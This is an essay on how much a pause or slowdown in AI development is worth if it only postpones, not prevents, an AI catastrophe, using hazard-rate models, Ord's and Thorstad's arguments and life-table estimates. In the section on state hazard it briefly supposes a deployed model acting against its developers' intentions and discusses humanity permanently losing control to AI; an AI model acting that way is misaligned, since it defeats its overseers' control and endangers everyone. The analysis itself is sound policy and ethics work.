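# The value of postponing an AI catastrophe that is not prevented

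## The difference between postponing a catastrophe and preventing it

Advanced AI might cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of control over their future. Many of the policies that researchers and governments discuss in response would slow AI development. A slowdown could prevent the catastrophe, in the sense of making it less likely ever to happen. It could also merely postpone the catastrophe, so that it comes later but is just as likely to happen eventually. People who ask for more time generally hope for prevention, but they may get only postponement, and it isn't obvious how valuable that would be.

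A ten-year pause on dangerous AI would postpone a catastrophe without making it less likely if nobody made progress on safety during the pause, no government got better at oversight, and the danger returned unchanged afterward. People would gain up to ten years that the catastrophe might otherwise have taken from them, but they would also wait ten years longer for any medical or economic benefits of AI. A government able to impose such a pause would have to decide whether the added years justify delaying those benefits.

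Calls for more time multiplied in 2026, many from the people who build AI systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace the same day. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to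 people. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Legislators had passed no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

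The proposed delays are much shorter than ten years, and their advocates intend to use the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes using it to learn how harmful a technology is from using it to build protection against the harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan writes that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. Taken literally, that would make the ten-year pause worthless, and the people who would live through those ten years could reasonably object.

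In the choice above, "catastrophe" means only human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the common, broader usage and applies "catastrophic" to harms such as several million deaths. Extinction and permanent loss of control can each happen only once, whereas a disaster that kills millions can be followed by another. The two are not equally bad for the people alive at the time, because extinction kills them, while a loss of control might leave many of them living under arrangements they can no longer change.

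### Hazard rates and the chance of survival

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that the catastrophe happens now if it has not happened already. Adding the hazards of successive months or years gives the cumulative hazard, though the probability of catastrophe grows a little more slowly than this sum. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. The probability is lower because the catastrophe can happen in December only if it did not happen in the previous eleven months. For a cumulative hazard H, the probability that the catastrophe has happened is 1 − e^(−H), and the probability of survival is e^(−H).

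If the hazard is a constant 2 percent a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−0.02t), which is about 50 percent after 35 years and 13.5 percent after 100. The expected time left is 1/0.02, or 50 years. This is longer than the 35-year median because a few possible futures last a very long time. The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and it is low compared with some others. Gan, for example, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project's forecasters in which the chance of losing control is 75 percent over eighteen months.

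Under a constant hazard, a civilisation's expected remaining time does not change as it survives. If it could expect 50 years at the start, it can still expect 50 more after surviving 35. The cumulative hazard also grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, however small the constant hazard.

Catastrophe remains certain eventually unless the hazard falls fast enough. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that long-run survival is possible if and only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. Suppose the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and shrinks continuously at a rate of 5 percent a year. The total is then 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−0.4), about 67 percent. After fifty years, the remaining risk over all future time is about 3 percent. A civilisation has reached lasting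 safety when the hazard has fallen so far that the total remaining risk is small, as in this example.

A slower decline may not be enough. If the hazard is 2 percent a year now, half that in ten years, a third in twenty, a quarter in thirty, and so on, it approaches zero, but its sum over time grows without limit. About 40 percent of such futures would survive a thousand years, but none would survive forever. So evidence that the danger is falling each year does not by itself show that the world is on the way to lasting safety.

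### A pause, a lower hazard and an end to the hazard

Three interventions on the 2 percent hazard show how much postponing a catastrophe can differ from preventing it. The first is the pause, which removes the hazard for ten years, after which it returns to 2 percent. The second permanently halves the hazard to 1 percent. The third ends it immediately.

| Intervention | Survive 35 years | Survive 100 years | Expected time left | Eventual catastrophe |
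|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13.5% | 50 years | Certain |
| Ten years without hazard | 61% | 16.5% | 60 years | Certain |
| Hazard halved for good | 70% | 37% | 100 years | Certain |
| Hazard ended | 100% | 100% | No finite figure | Never |

The pause moves every possible date of catastrophe ten years later and changes nothing else. Halving the yearly hazard adds much more expected time, 50 years, but the eventual catastrophe is still certain, so strictly speaking this is also a postponement. Most people would call it prevention, and over a limited period they would be right, since the chance of catastrophe within the next hundred years falls from 86.5 percent to 63 percent. Even the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe within 35 years from 50 percent to 39 percent. Neither policy changes the probability over all time, so a claim that some measure "reduces the risk" means little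 unless the speaker names the period.

If the hazard ends, the expected time left is infinite, because nothing else in this small model can end human civilisation. In reality, other things can. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural hazard of extinction, from asteroids and the like, below one in 870,000 a year. If only that hazard remained, and stayed constant, the expected time left would exceed 870,000 years. The realistic comparison is therefore between gains of ten or fifty years and gains of hundreds of thousands of years, without accounting for how good those years would be or who would live them.

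### State hazard and step hazard

The pause in the table removes the whole hazard for ten years. Whether an actual pause could do so depends on where the danger comes from. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up with the time spent in a risky condition. For example, a powerful model in daily use might act against its developers' intentions on any given day, so more days of use mean more chances for this to happen. Step hazard comes from advancing AI to a more capable level, when developers train a system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far they advance, regardless of how long they take.

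A pause on new development removes the risk from each new step (step hazard) but not the risk from systems already in use (state hazard). Suppose step hazard makes up 1.5 percentage points of the 2 percent annual risk, and state hazard the other 0.5. A ten-year pause then lowers the annual risk to 0.5 percent while it lasts, rather than zero, and the expected time before a catastrophe rises from 50 years to about 57, rather than 60. If the entire 2 percent were state hazard, the pause would add no time.

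Slowing down without stopping spreads the same steps over more years, so each year carries less step hazard but the total does not change. The world also spends longer at each level of capability, which gives state hazard more time to build up. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI takes five years at full speed to pass through a dangerous range of capability, with no hazard beyond it. The steps carry a cumulative hazard of 0.2, spread evenly over the range, and the state hazard is 2 percent a year throughout.

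At full speed the cumulative hazard is 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. At half speed the passage takes ten years. The steps still contribute 0.2, but the state hazard now contributes 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 33 percent. After five years the slowdown looks safer, because the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 18 percent, against 26 percent at full speed. The extra danger comes in the second five years, when the faster world would already be safe.

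Without the step hazard, the slowdown doesn't even postpone a catastrophe. Both worlds face the same 2 percent a year for the first five years, and the slower one faces it for five more. With only the step hazard, half speed postpones the danger without reducing it. The total hazard stays at 0.2, so the eventual probability of catastrophe is 18 percent at either speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse state hazard in general. They assume the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so each level adds its own hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress through a given range of levels therefore never raises the total. If technology eventually becomes safe, acceleration lowers the probability of catastrophe, and if it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because it keeps a positive hazard in place forever. They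 imagine the world sent back to 1924. The hazard might be lower there, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero.

This is a serious argument against slowing everything down, but a weaker one against slowing AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their basic result holds only if all the technologies that affect the hazard speed up or slow down together. If defences keep improving while AI is delayed, the delay can lower the total risk. The result may also fail where moving faster makes each step more dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter commentary on the paper, quotes a passage on this exception, in which faster growth raises the risk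 from experiments if doubling the pace of risky experiments more than doubles the hazard per year. A rushed training run with half the usual testing is an obvious candidate, though nobody has measured how much danger the rush adds.

Delay can also increase the risk from dangers other than AI. Superintelligent AI might protect people against engineered diseases or other new weapons, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a later arrival leaves them exposed for longer. By this argument, delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the danger from AI is small. The paper also mentions a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up during a delay and could allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. In that case the danger from AI would be greater after the pause than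 before it.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related distinction. Some possible end dates for humanity, such as a collision with a large asteroid, do not depend on what people do. Others, such as extinction through a dangerous technology, may come sooner if progress speeds up or later if it slows down. Slowing progress postpones only the second kind. Step hazard from AI fits the second kind well. State hazard from models already in use fits it badly, because people made those models but halting new ones would not make them safer.

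### Three terms from ethics

How much the added years matter also depends on moral views. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, usually someone who exists now or will exist whatever we choose. The added years then matter because they are good for the people who live them. On most versions of this view, the fact that someone would have a happy life is not a reason to bring them into existence.

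On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people now alive will die even if humanity survives, but that if it goes extinct, nobody will outlive them. On the total view, the main loss from extinction is the flourishing lives that would have followed.

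Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 2 percent a year, a benefit 35 years away would count for about half as much as it would today. The 2 percent hazard reduces the benefit's value by the same amount, but only because there may be no one left to enjoy it. Pure time preference applies even when the benefit is certain to arrive.

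## What added years are worth if the danger never ends

If the hazard stays constant forever, a catastrophe will eventually happen whatever anyone does. A holder of the total view can still try to make the time before it longer or better, and a pause makes it longer. People often say that added years matter to anyone who cares mainly about the present generation, while a holder of the total view should care only about whether humanity ends up safe. That can be right only if humanity can end up safe, in which case a delay of ten years can seem trivial next to all the lives that could follow.

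### The value of a future under constant hazard

Let v be the value of one year, meaning the total wellbeing of everyone alive during it, and assume for now that every year is equally good. A year that lies t years ahead adds its value only if the catastrophe has not happened by then. Under a constant hazard h, the probability of this is e^(−ht). The expected value of the whole future, V, is v multiplied by these probabilities, added up over all future time. The area under the curve e^(−ht) is 1/h, so

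V = v/h

With a hazard of 2 percent a year, the future is worth 50 times as much as a single year.

If a pause removes the hazard completely for d years, people are certain to live through those years, which are worth dv. The same hazard then returns, so the rest of the future is worth v/h, as it was at the start. The total is dv + v/h, so the pause adds exactly dv.

A ten-year pause adds ten years to the value of the future, whatever the annual hazard. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, the pause raises that value from 5 years to 15. At 0.1 percent, it raises it from 1,000 years to 1,010. The pause therefore triples the value of the future in the more dangerous world and adds 1 percent in the safer one. With about eight billion people alive, ten years is some 80 billion life-years. The total view counts all of them equally, including the years lived by children born during the pause.

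So it is a mistake to think that the total view always ignores delay. If the hazard is permanent and constant, a complete pause has no value on this view except the time it adds. (This assumes that v is positive. If human life contained more suffering than happiness, the added years would make things worse.)

A pause on AI would leave other dangers in place, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to AI's share of the total hazard, as it is to step hazard's share when a pause removes only step hazard. If AI accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the 2 percent annual hazard, ten years without the AI hazard add about 2.3 expected years. In this kind of world, the value of a pause depends more on how much of the danger comes from AI than on how dangerous the world is overall.

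### Whether the end date moves

In the formula v/h, every year is equally good. Ord drops that assumption in his chapter on humanity's trajectory. He draws a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment, for example total happiness minus total suffering. The value of the future is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end. He gives no extra weight to earlier years, and the curve can take any shape.

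Ord uses the curve to ask what happens if all forms of progress, from science to moral norms, move ahead by one year. The whole curve shifts one year to the left, so people skip a year at today's level and everything after it arrives a year sooner. The benefit depends on whether the end date moves with progress. If it does not (Ord calls such a date exogenous), humanity gains a year at the end, at whatever level it has reached by then. The advance is then worth about v_τ − v₀, where v₀ is the value of the present year and v_τ the value of the final one. This could be a great deal if life will eventually be much better than it is now.

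An endogenous end date, one that depends on progress, comes sooner when progress speeds up. The simplest example, which Ord gives in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), is an invention that leads to extinction soon after someone makes it. If progress advances by a year, humanity reaches every later stage a year sooner, including the invention. It loses a year at today's value and gains no extra year at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

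This result is surprising because the advanced curve lies above the original for almost its entire length, so people are better off at nearly every date than they would have been. The loss comes entirely in the last year, when the advanced world has already ended but the slower one is having its best year. Ord thinks economists have tended to miss this because their models let progress continue forever, so there is no final year to lose.

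A delay is the same operation in reverse, so Ord's formulas apply with the sign changed. A one-year delay inserts a year at roughly today's level before progress resumes. If the end date moves too, the future gains that year and loses nothing, so the delay is worth v₀. This agrees with the pause formula above and holds for a future of any shape. If the end date stays put, the inserted year displaces the final year, and the delay reduces the future's value by v_τ − v₀. In either case, a one-year delay has the same value whether humanity has a million years left or a billion, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level.

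Nobody knows whether humanity's end will come at a fixed date or shift with the pace of progress. Ord points out that if the final years will be ten times as good as the present, a 10 percent chance of a fixed end date is enough to make a general advance worthwhile in expectation. On the same assumption, anyone who wants to delay all progress would need to be more than 90 percent sure that this would delay the end too. Some evidence supports that view, since natural extinction risk is very low and Ord thinks that progress has introduced larger dangers. But he declines to say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad.

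In Ord's framework, a permanent slowdown is worth far more than a single delay. If progress ran 1 percent slower forever and the end came correspondingly later, humanity would spend 1 percent longer at every level, and the value of the future would rise by 1 percent. For a future of a million years, that is worth 10,000 years at the average level. But Ord doubts that permanent changes of speed are easy to achieve. Inventions that seem to speed up history permanently have often just arrived earlier than they otherwise would have. The same doubt applies to slowdowns. If governments restrain AI for thirty years and their successors then let developers catch up, the restraint delays progress by at most thirty years.

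### Growth and danger can stop separately

Ord's delay holds back all progress at once, and either postpones the danger too or does not. An AI policy might instead stop the danger while the rest of the economy keeps growing, or stop growth while the danger continues. Whether a pause does any good can depend on which of these happens.

If the value of a year grows at a constant rate g, lower than the constant hazard h, the value of the future is v/(h − g), where v is now the value of the present year. With the same hazard of 2 percent a year and growth of 1 percent, the future is worth 100 of today's years, rather than 50 without growth. The table shows how a ten-year pause changes this figure. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Ord or any other source.

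| During the ten years | Value of the ten years | Value of everything after | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and hazard both continue (no pause) | 9.5 | 90.5 | 100 | None |
| Growth continues, hazard stops | 10.5 | 110.5 | 121 | +21 |
| Growth and hazard both stop | 10 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Growth stops, hazard continues | 9.1 | 81.9 | 90.9 | −9.1 |

If a ten-year pause stops both the hazard and growth, the world resumes where it left off, and the gain is ten years. If it stops only the hazard, the gain is about 21 of today's years, because the ten years are slightly better than today's and the people who come out of the pause are about 10 percent better off than those who entered it, with their whole future still ahead of them. If it stops only growth, people lose about nine of today's years, because they wait ten years for a better life while the danger continues at its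 usual rate.

Ord's simple formulas come close to all three results. In this example, the final year before the catastrophe, averaged over its possible dates, is worth twice as much as the present year. Delaying only the danger by ten years adds ten years at the final level, worth 20 present years. Delaying everything adds ten years at today's level, worth 10. Delaying only growth replaces ten years at the final level with ten at today's, a loss of 10. The exact figures differ slightly because ten years is not a small change when the expected time left is 50 years.

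A pause on training the most capable models would come closest to the 21-year gain if AI caused all of the hazard and none of the growth. Neither is true, and a pause that also delayed useful applications of AI would move toward the 10-year case. A recession or general hostility to technology that left dangerous systems running would be closer to the loss case. A ten-year pause could therefore be worth as much as 21 years, or it could do more harm than good. All three results assume the total view and no hope of lasting safety.

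Unlike the gain of d times v, the gain in the 21-year case also depends on the hazard. If the hazard were 1.5 percent instead of 2 and growth were the same, the pause would add about 32 of today's years, because people would have longer to enjoy being better off after the pause.

Growth in total wellbeing is uncertain because the total view counts people as well as how well they live, and the number of people may fall. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites demographers' projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any catastrophe. If a falling population made each year worth 1 percent less than the one before, ten years without hazard would add only about as much value as six of today's years. But digital minds might multiply far faster than humans do, if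 people create them and if their lives count.

### Why high permanent risk lowers the stakes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses a formula similar to v/h to attack many longtermists' claim that reducing the risk of human extinction is astronomically valuable. Longtermists often add that this risk is very high. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19 percent chance of extinction by the same date. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the two claims are in tension, though they seem to support each other.

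Thorstad uses a model from Ord that divides the future into centuries, each with the same risk r of extinction. A century is worth v if humanity survives it and nothing if humanity dies out, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries that humanity survives, while at 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand.

If a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the gain is f times v. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Eliminating the risk for one century is worth one century, and eliminating it for N centuries is worth N. This matches the gain of d times v from a pause. Both results hold because people who survive this century go on to face the next one, which is just as dangerous.

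Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one. If we compare equal reductions in percentage points instead, the result is worse for the pessimist. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the starting risk is 0.2 percent, but only half a year when it is 20 percent, because survivors in the more dangerous world have a much shorter expected future.

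Thorstad tries several ways to restore the enormous value of reducing risk. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only half a century when it is 20 percent. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures rise to 49,950 and 4.5. Faster growth therefore makes a low-risk future astronomically valuable but adds little to the value of a high-risk one. Even a policy that cut the risk in every future century by 10 percent would gain only five-ninths of a century if that risk started at 20 percent.

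A century of everybody's life is worth far less than an astronomical amount, but it is still an enormous benefit by the standards of ordinary policy, and Thorstad accepts that reducing extinction risk may be quite valuable. His model removes the argument that even a minute reduction must outweigh everything else. An action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth of its original amount is worth a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. A ten-year pause that really removed the hazard would be worth a tenth of a century, which is not minute, and Thorstad's argument would not reduce that value.

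### Risk in one period and risk over all time

Thorstad traces part of the disagreement to two ways of stating a risk. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If each period has risk r, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

Thorstad's main example is a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that the calculation works only if the reduction is in cumulative risk over the full billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall below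 about two in a million, and later generations would all have to keep it there for ten million centuries. Two in a million is around 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 percent that many longtermists expect for this century.

With a 2 percent annual hazard, a ten-year pause in the danger raises the chance of surviving to any later date by 22 percent of its previous value. That percentage can make the long-term benefit look larger than it is. The chance of surviving a thousand years rises only from about 2 in a billion to about 2.5 in a billion. Nearly all of the ten-year gain in expected survival comes from people living in the next century or two. In one respect, a pause is more practical than keeping the hazard low forever, because it requires nothing from people who are not yet born.

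Thorstad's criticism is not decisive against Bostrom. Bostrom's arithmetic is sound if the danger is concentrated in the near future and humanity would be safe afterward, because a small cut in this century's risk would then raise the chance of a billion-year future by nearly the same amount. The dispute is over whether that assumption is true, and Thorstad finds the arguments for a short period of danger inconclusive.

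Thorstad also accuses longtermists of forgetting background risk, the danger from everything a policy does not affect. A well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie is for a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent. On the most favourable of their three models, which assumes that humanity would otherwise live on for a million years, the programme would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per life-year saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. When he also assumes that the programme helps only in the present century, it rises to between $250 and $1,000. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100.

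Background risk limits the value of preventing an AI catastrophe in the same way. In the earlier example with a 2 percent annual hazard and no growth, if AI accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the hazard, eliminating the danger from AI forever would raise people's expected future from 50 years to 200, a gain of 150. Pausing that danger for ten years would add 7.3 years. Prevention is about twenty times as valuable as postponement in this example, a large difference but not an astronomical one. The difference would be much larger if the other dangers were small.

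### What changes if the hazard is uncertain or falling

Several of Thorstad's critics reply that nobody can be sure the hazard is both high and permanent. In *x risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that constant risk is possible but thinks it is far from certain, so he argues that we should also give some credence to futures in which the risk falls. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he argues more generally that a model that deserves only 1 percent credence can make the expected stakes very high, even if the stakes are low under a rival model that deserves 99 percent.

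Uncertainty has a similar effect even if the hazard is constant, because V = v/h rises steeply as h falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, contrasts two economists' views of the annual extinction risk: Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be right, the future is worth either 1,000 or 10,000 years, an average of 5,500. Averaging the hazards first would give about 1,800. The lower hazard has more influence on the 5,500-year average because most of the expected future lies in the world where that hazard is correct.

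This seems right as a reply to Thorstad. Uncertainty about a constant hazard raises the value of the future and of permanently lowering the hazard. But it doesn't raise the value of a pause that merely postpones a catastrophe, because ten years without hazard add ten years whether the hazard is Stern's or Ng's, and so add ten years on average.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes there is only a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable at all, and a 10 percent chance that people who escape one catastrophe would avoid the others until risk gets that low. Together these divide the value of reducing extinction risk by about 100. He argues that this makes almost no practical difference if the future could hold 10^52 happy people, a figure he takes from Bostrom. He adds that even a civilisation that lasts only 10,000 years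 might create immense value in that time.

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on small chances of enormous value, and not everyone accepts that these should guide decisions. One commenter on the post objected that in practice, larger promised rewards tend to be less likely to arrive. Another thought the extra assumptions would make longtermism less attractive to many people, including its funders. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to a pause. A small chance of an immense future makes it very important to get through the dangerous period, but a pause that delays both the danger and the eventual safety by ten years doesn't change the chance of getting through, so it still adds only ten years at today's value.

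A falling hazard can change this result. Ord notes that a future that is certain to end can still have infinite expected value if the chance of survival falls slowly enough. The earlier example, in which a 2 percent hazard halves in ten years and falls to a third of its starting level in twenty, is of this kind. Over the next 1,000 years, humanity's expected survival time is about 490 years in that example, compared with 50 under a constant 2 percent hazard.

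If that example includes a ten-year pause, and the work that lowers the danger stops too, the danger returns at 2 percent and declines from there. The pause then adds about 6 years within the next 1,000, and the remaining 4 or so come later. If the work continues during the pause, the danger returns at 1 percent and keeps falling, and the pause adds about 72 years.

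## What delay gives to people already alive

Suppose an AI catastrophe is certain to kill everyone, and a policy can change only the date. Suppose also that AI brings no great benefits before then, such as life-saving medicine, so nothing is lost by waiting. On the total view, each year of delay is worth a full year of everyone's life, as it was under a constant hazard. The figure is different for someone who cares only about people already alive, because most of them will die of something else within several decades.

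### Counting the life-years

A life table shows what share of people would survive to each age at current death rates. GeoRank, a statistics website, publishes one for the world in 2026, based on the United Nations' World Population Prospects. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projection of the number of people in each five-year age group, with 8.30 billion in total and a median age of 31. Neither source estimates the value of a delay, but combining them gives the number of today's people who would still be alive in each year of it. The sum of those numbers is the total years of life they would live during the delay.

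A ten-year delay gives people now alive about 80 billion life-years, an average of 9.6 years each. A fifty-year delay gives them 309 billion, or 37 each, and a hundred-year delay 372 billion, or 45 each. The table shows how the gain depends on age. Its last row comes from a simpler model, explained below.

| Years gained per person | 10-year delay | 50-year delay | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
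| Aged 10 now | 10.0 | 48 | 67 |
| Aged 30 now | 9.9 | 44 | 48 |
| Aged 50 now | 9.7 | 30 | 30 |
| Aged 70 now | 8.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Everyone alive now, on average | 9.6 | 37 | 45 |
| Simple model | 8.8 | 28.5 | 36.7 |

A ten-year delay benefits a child and a 50-year-old almost equally, and a 70-year-old not much less. Longer delays increasingly favour the young. About four-fifths of the benefit from the second fifty years of delay goes to people who are under 20 today.

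The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Death rates will probably keep falling, so the 2026 table understates how long people will live. Population Education (2025) reports that the UN expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 73 years in 2024 to about 77 by 2054. But a disproportionate share of the world's children live in Africa, where life expectancy is only 65, so a world-average table overstates how many years children have left. Neither error matters much for a ten-year delay, which nearly everyone would survive. Weighting the years by health would lower all the figures, especially those for long delays, which mainly add years in middle and old age.

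The simple model uses two assumptions from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: people have 40 years left on average, and their chance of dying is the same every year. That chance must then be 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and a delay of d years gives each person

40 × (1 − e^(−d/40))

years. Bostrom gets 40 by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. This is somewhat low, since life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, and someone who has already reached 30 can expect to live to 78. But most of the gap between the model and the life table comes from the constant death rate. It implies that 22 percent of today's people would die of ordinary causes within ten years, whereas the life table implies about 8 percent. If we raise the average in the model from 40 years to 45, the value of a fifty-year delay only rises from 28.5 years to 30.

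### Why the value levels off

Each year of delay gives one year of life to everyone alive today who lives through it. That is 8.3 billion people at the start, 7.6 billion after ten years, 3.6 billion after fifty, and only a few million after a hundred. In the simple model, the value of the next year falls by about 2.5 percent a year, so the total approaches a limit of 40 years per person. With the life table, the limit is about 45 years.

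On the total view there is no such limit, because new people replace those who die. About 133 million children are born each year, based on the birth rate in *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic studies. Inter Press Service reports a projection of 10.3 billion people by 2078. If the population rises steadily to that level and stays there, the totals are roughly as follows.

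| Billions of life-years gained | 10-year delay | 50-year delay | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people alive now | 80 | 309 | 372 |
| Counting everyone who lives during the delay | 86 | 460 | 980 |

The two views barely differ on the value of a ten-year delay. For a delay of a century, the total view counts more than two and a half times as many life-years as the view that counts only people alive now. A second century adds about another trillion life-years on the total view, but almost none for people alive now.

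For people alive now, postponing the catastrophe by a century is worth almost as much as preventing it forever. Postponing it by fifty years is worth about five-sixths as much, and by ten years about a fifth. We can therefore adapt estimates of what prevention is worth to existing people to estimate the value of postponement.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated that the 7.6 billion people then alive had 247 billion life-years left. He subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which left 32.5 years each. His total is a third below the life-table figure because the world had fewer people in 2018, his subtraction has the same fault as Bostrom's, and 38 looks too old (Visic's age groups imply a mean of about 34 even now).

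Lewis then assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would lower the risk to 0.99 percent. He estimated that saving a life-year this way would cost between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. He concluded that reducing the risk was probably not the most cost-effective choice for someone with a person-affecting view, since the best global health programmes are cheaper, but that it compared well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare. The estimate depends heavily on his guesses about the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it.

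If the same programme postponed the catastrophe by ten years, it would give people about a fifth as many life-years as prevention, at over $40,000 each. If it postponed the catastrophe by a century, each life-year would cost about the same as with prevention. Lewis was replying to the common belief that reducing extinction risk matters only on the total view. His reply also applies to postponement, though a short postponement is a much more expensive way to help people.

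The levelling-off also depends on judging the whole delay in advance. Suppose a government instead renews a ten-year pause every decade, each time counting everyone then alive. Every renewal would give those people about nine years each, and the value would never level off, because "people alive now" would refer to a different group each time, even though the government's moral view had not changed. A government considering a two-hundred-year pause in 2026 would see almost no value in the second century, though people alive in that century would value it highly.

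### People who will exist whatever we choose

The narrowest version of the person-affecting view counts only people alive now. Bostrom uses this version, although he says in replies to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue it is the correct one. *Ethics of existential risk* cites the philosopher Jan Narveson as a defender of the position that future people, or people who may or may not come to exist, do not matter morally. It points out that a catastrophe could still be among the worst things imaginable on such a view, because it would cut short the lives of everyone now alive.

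Lewis distinguishes this narrow view from a wider one that also counts future people who will exist whatever we choose. His example is a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. Planting it harms nobody if only people alive now count, but on the wider view it harms the people who will be there when it explodes, provided they would have existed anyway. Resetting the timer to 1,050 years would have no value on the narrow view but would be worth several hundred billion life-years on the wider one.

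The difference can matter within decades. Suppose a policy postpones the catastrophe from 2036 to 2046. People alive in 2026 would gain about 72 billion life-years. The roughly 1.3 billion children under ten in 2036 would gain nearly 13 billion more, but the narrow view leaves them out, even though they would already be alive when the added years begin.

It is less clear whether they will exist whatever we choose. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* that almost any difference between two possible worlds eventually changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people are born. He makes the point about climate policy, but it applies equally to AI. A pause would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. Within a few years, most of the babies born would be different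 people from those who would have been born without it.

On a strict reading, almost the only people who will exist whatever we choose are those already alive or conceived before the policy had much effect. Most of the 13 billion life-years would not count, and the wider view would be almost the same as the narrow one. On a looser reading, one could hold that about 1.3 billion children will exist in either case, and that what matters is how well off they are, whoever they turn out to be. This keeps the judgement most people would want about the bomb, but it gives up the idea that a benefit must go to a particular person who would otherwise have been worse off. Lewis leaves open how to decide who will necessarily exist.

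### The non-identity problem

These difficulties are part of the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it through people whose lives are flawed but worth having. Their parents could have avoided the flaw only by having no child or by having a different, better-off child, so it is hard to say whom the parents have wronged.

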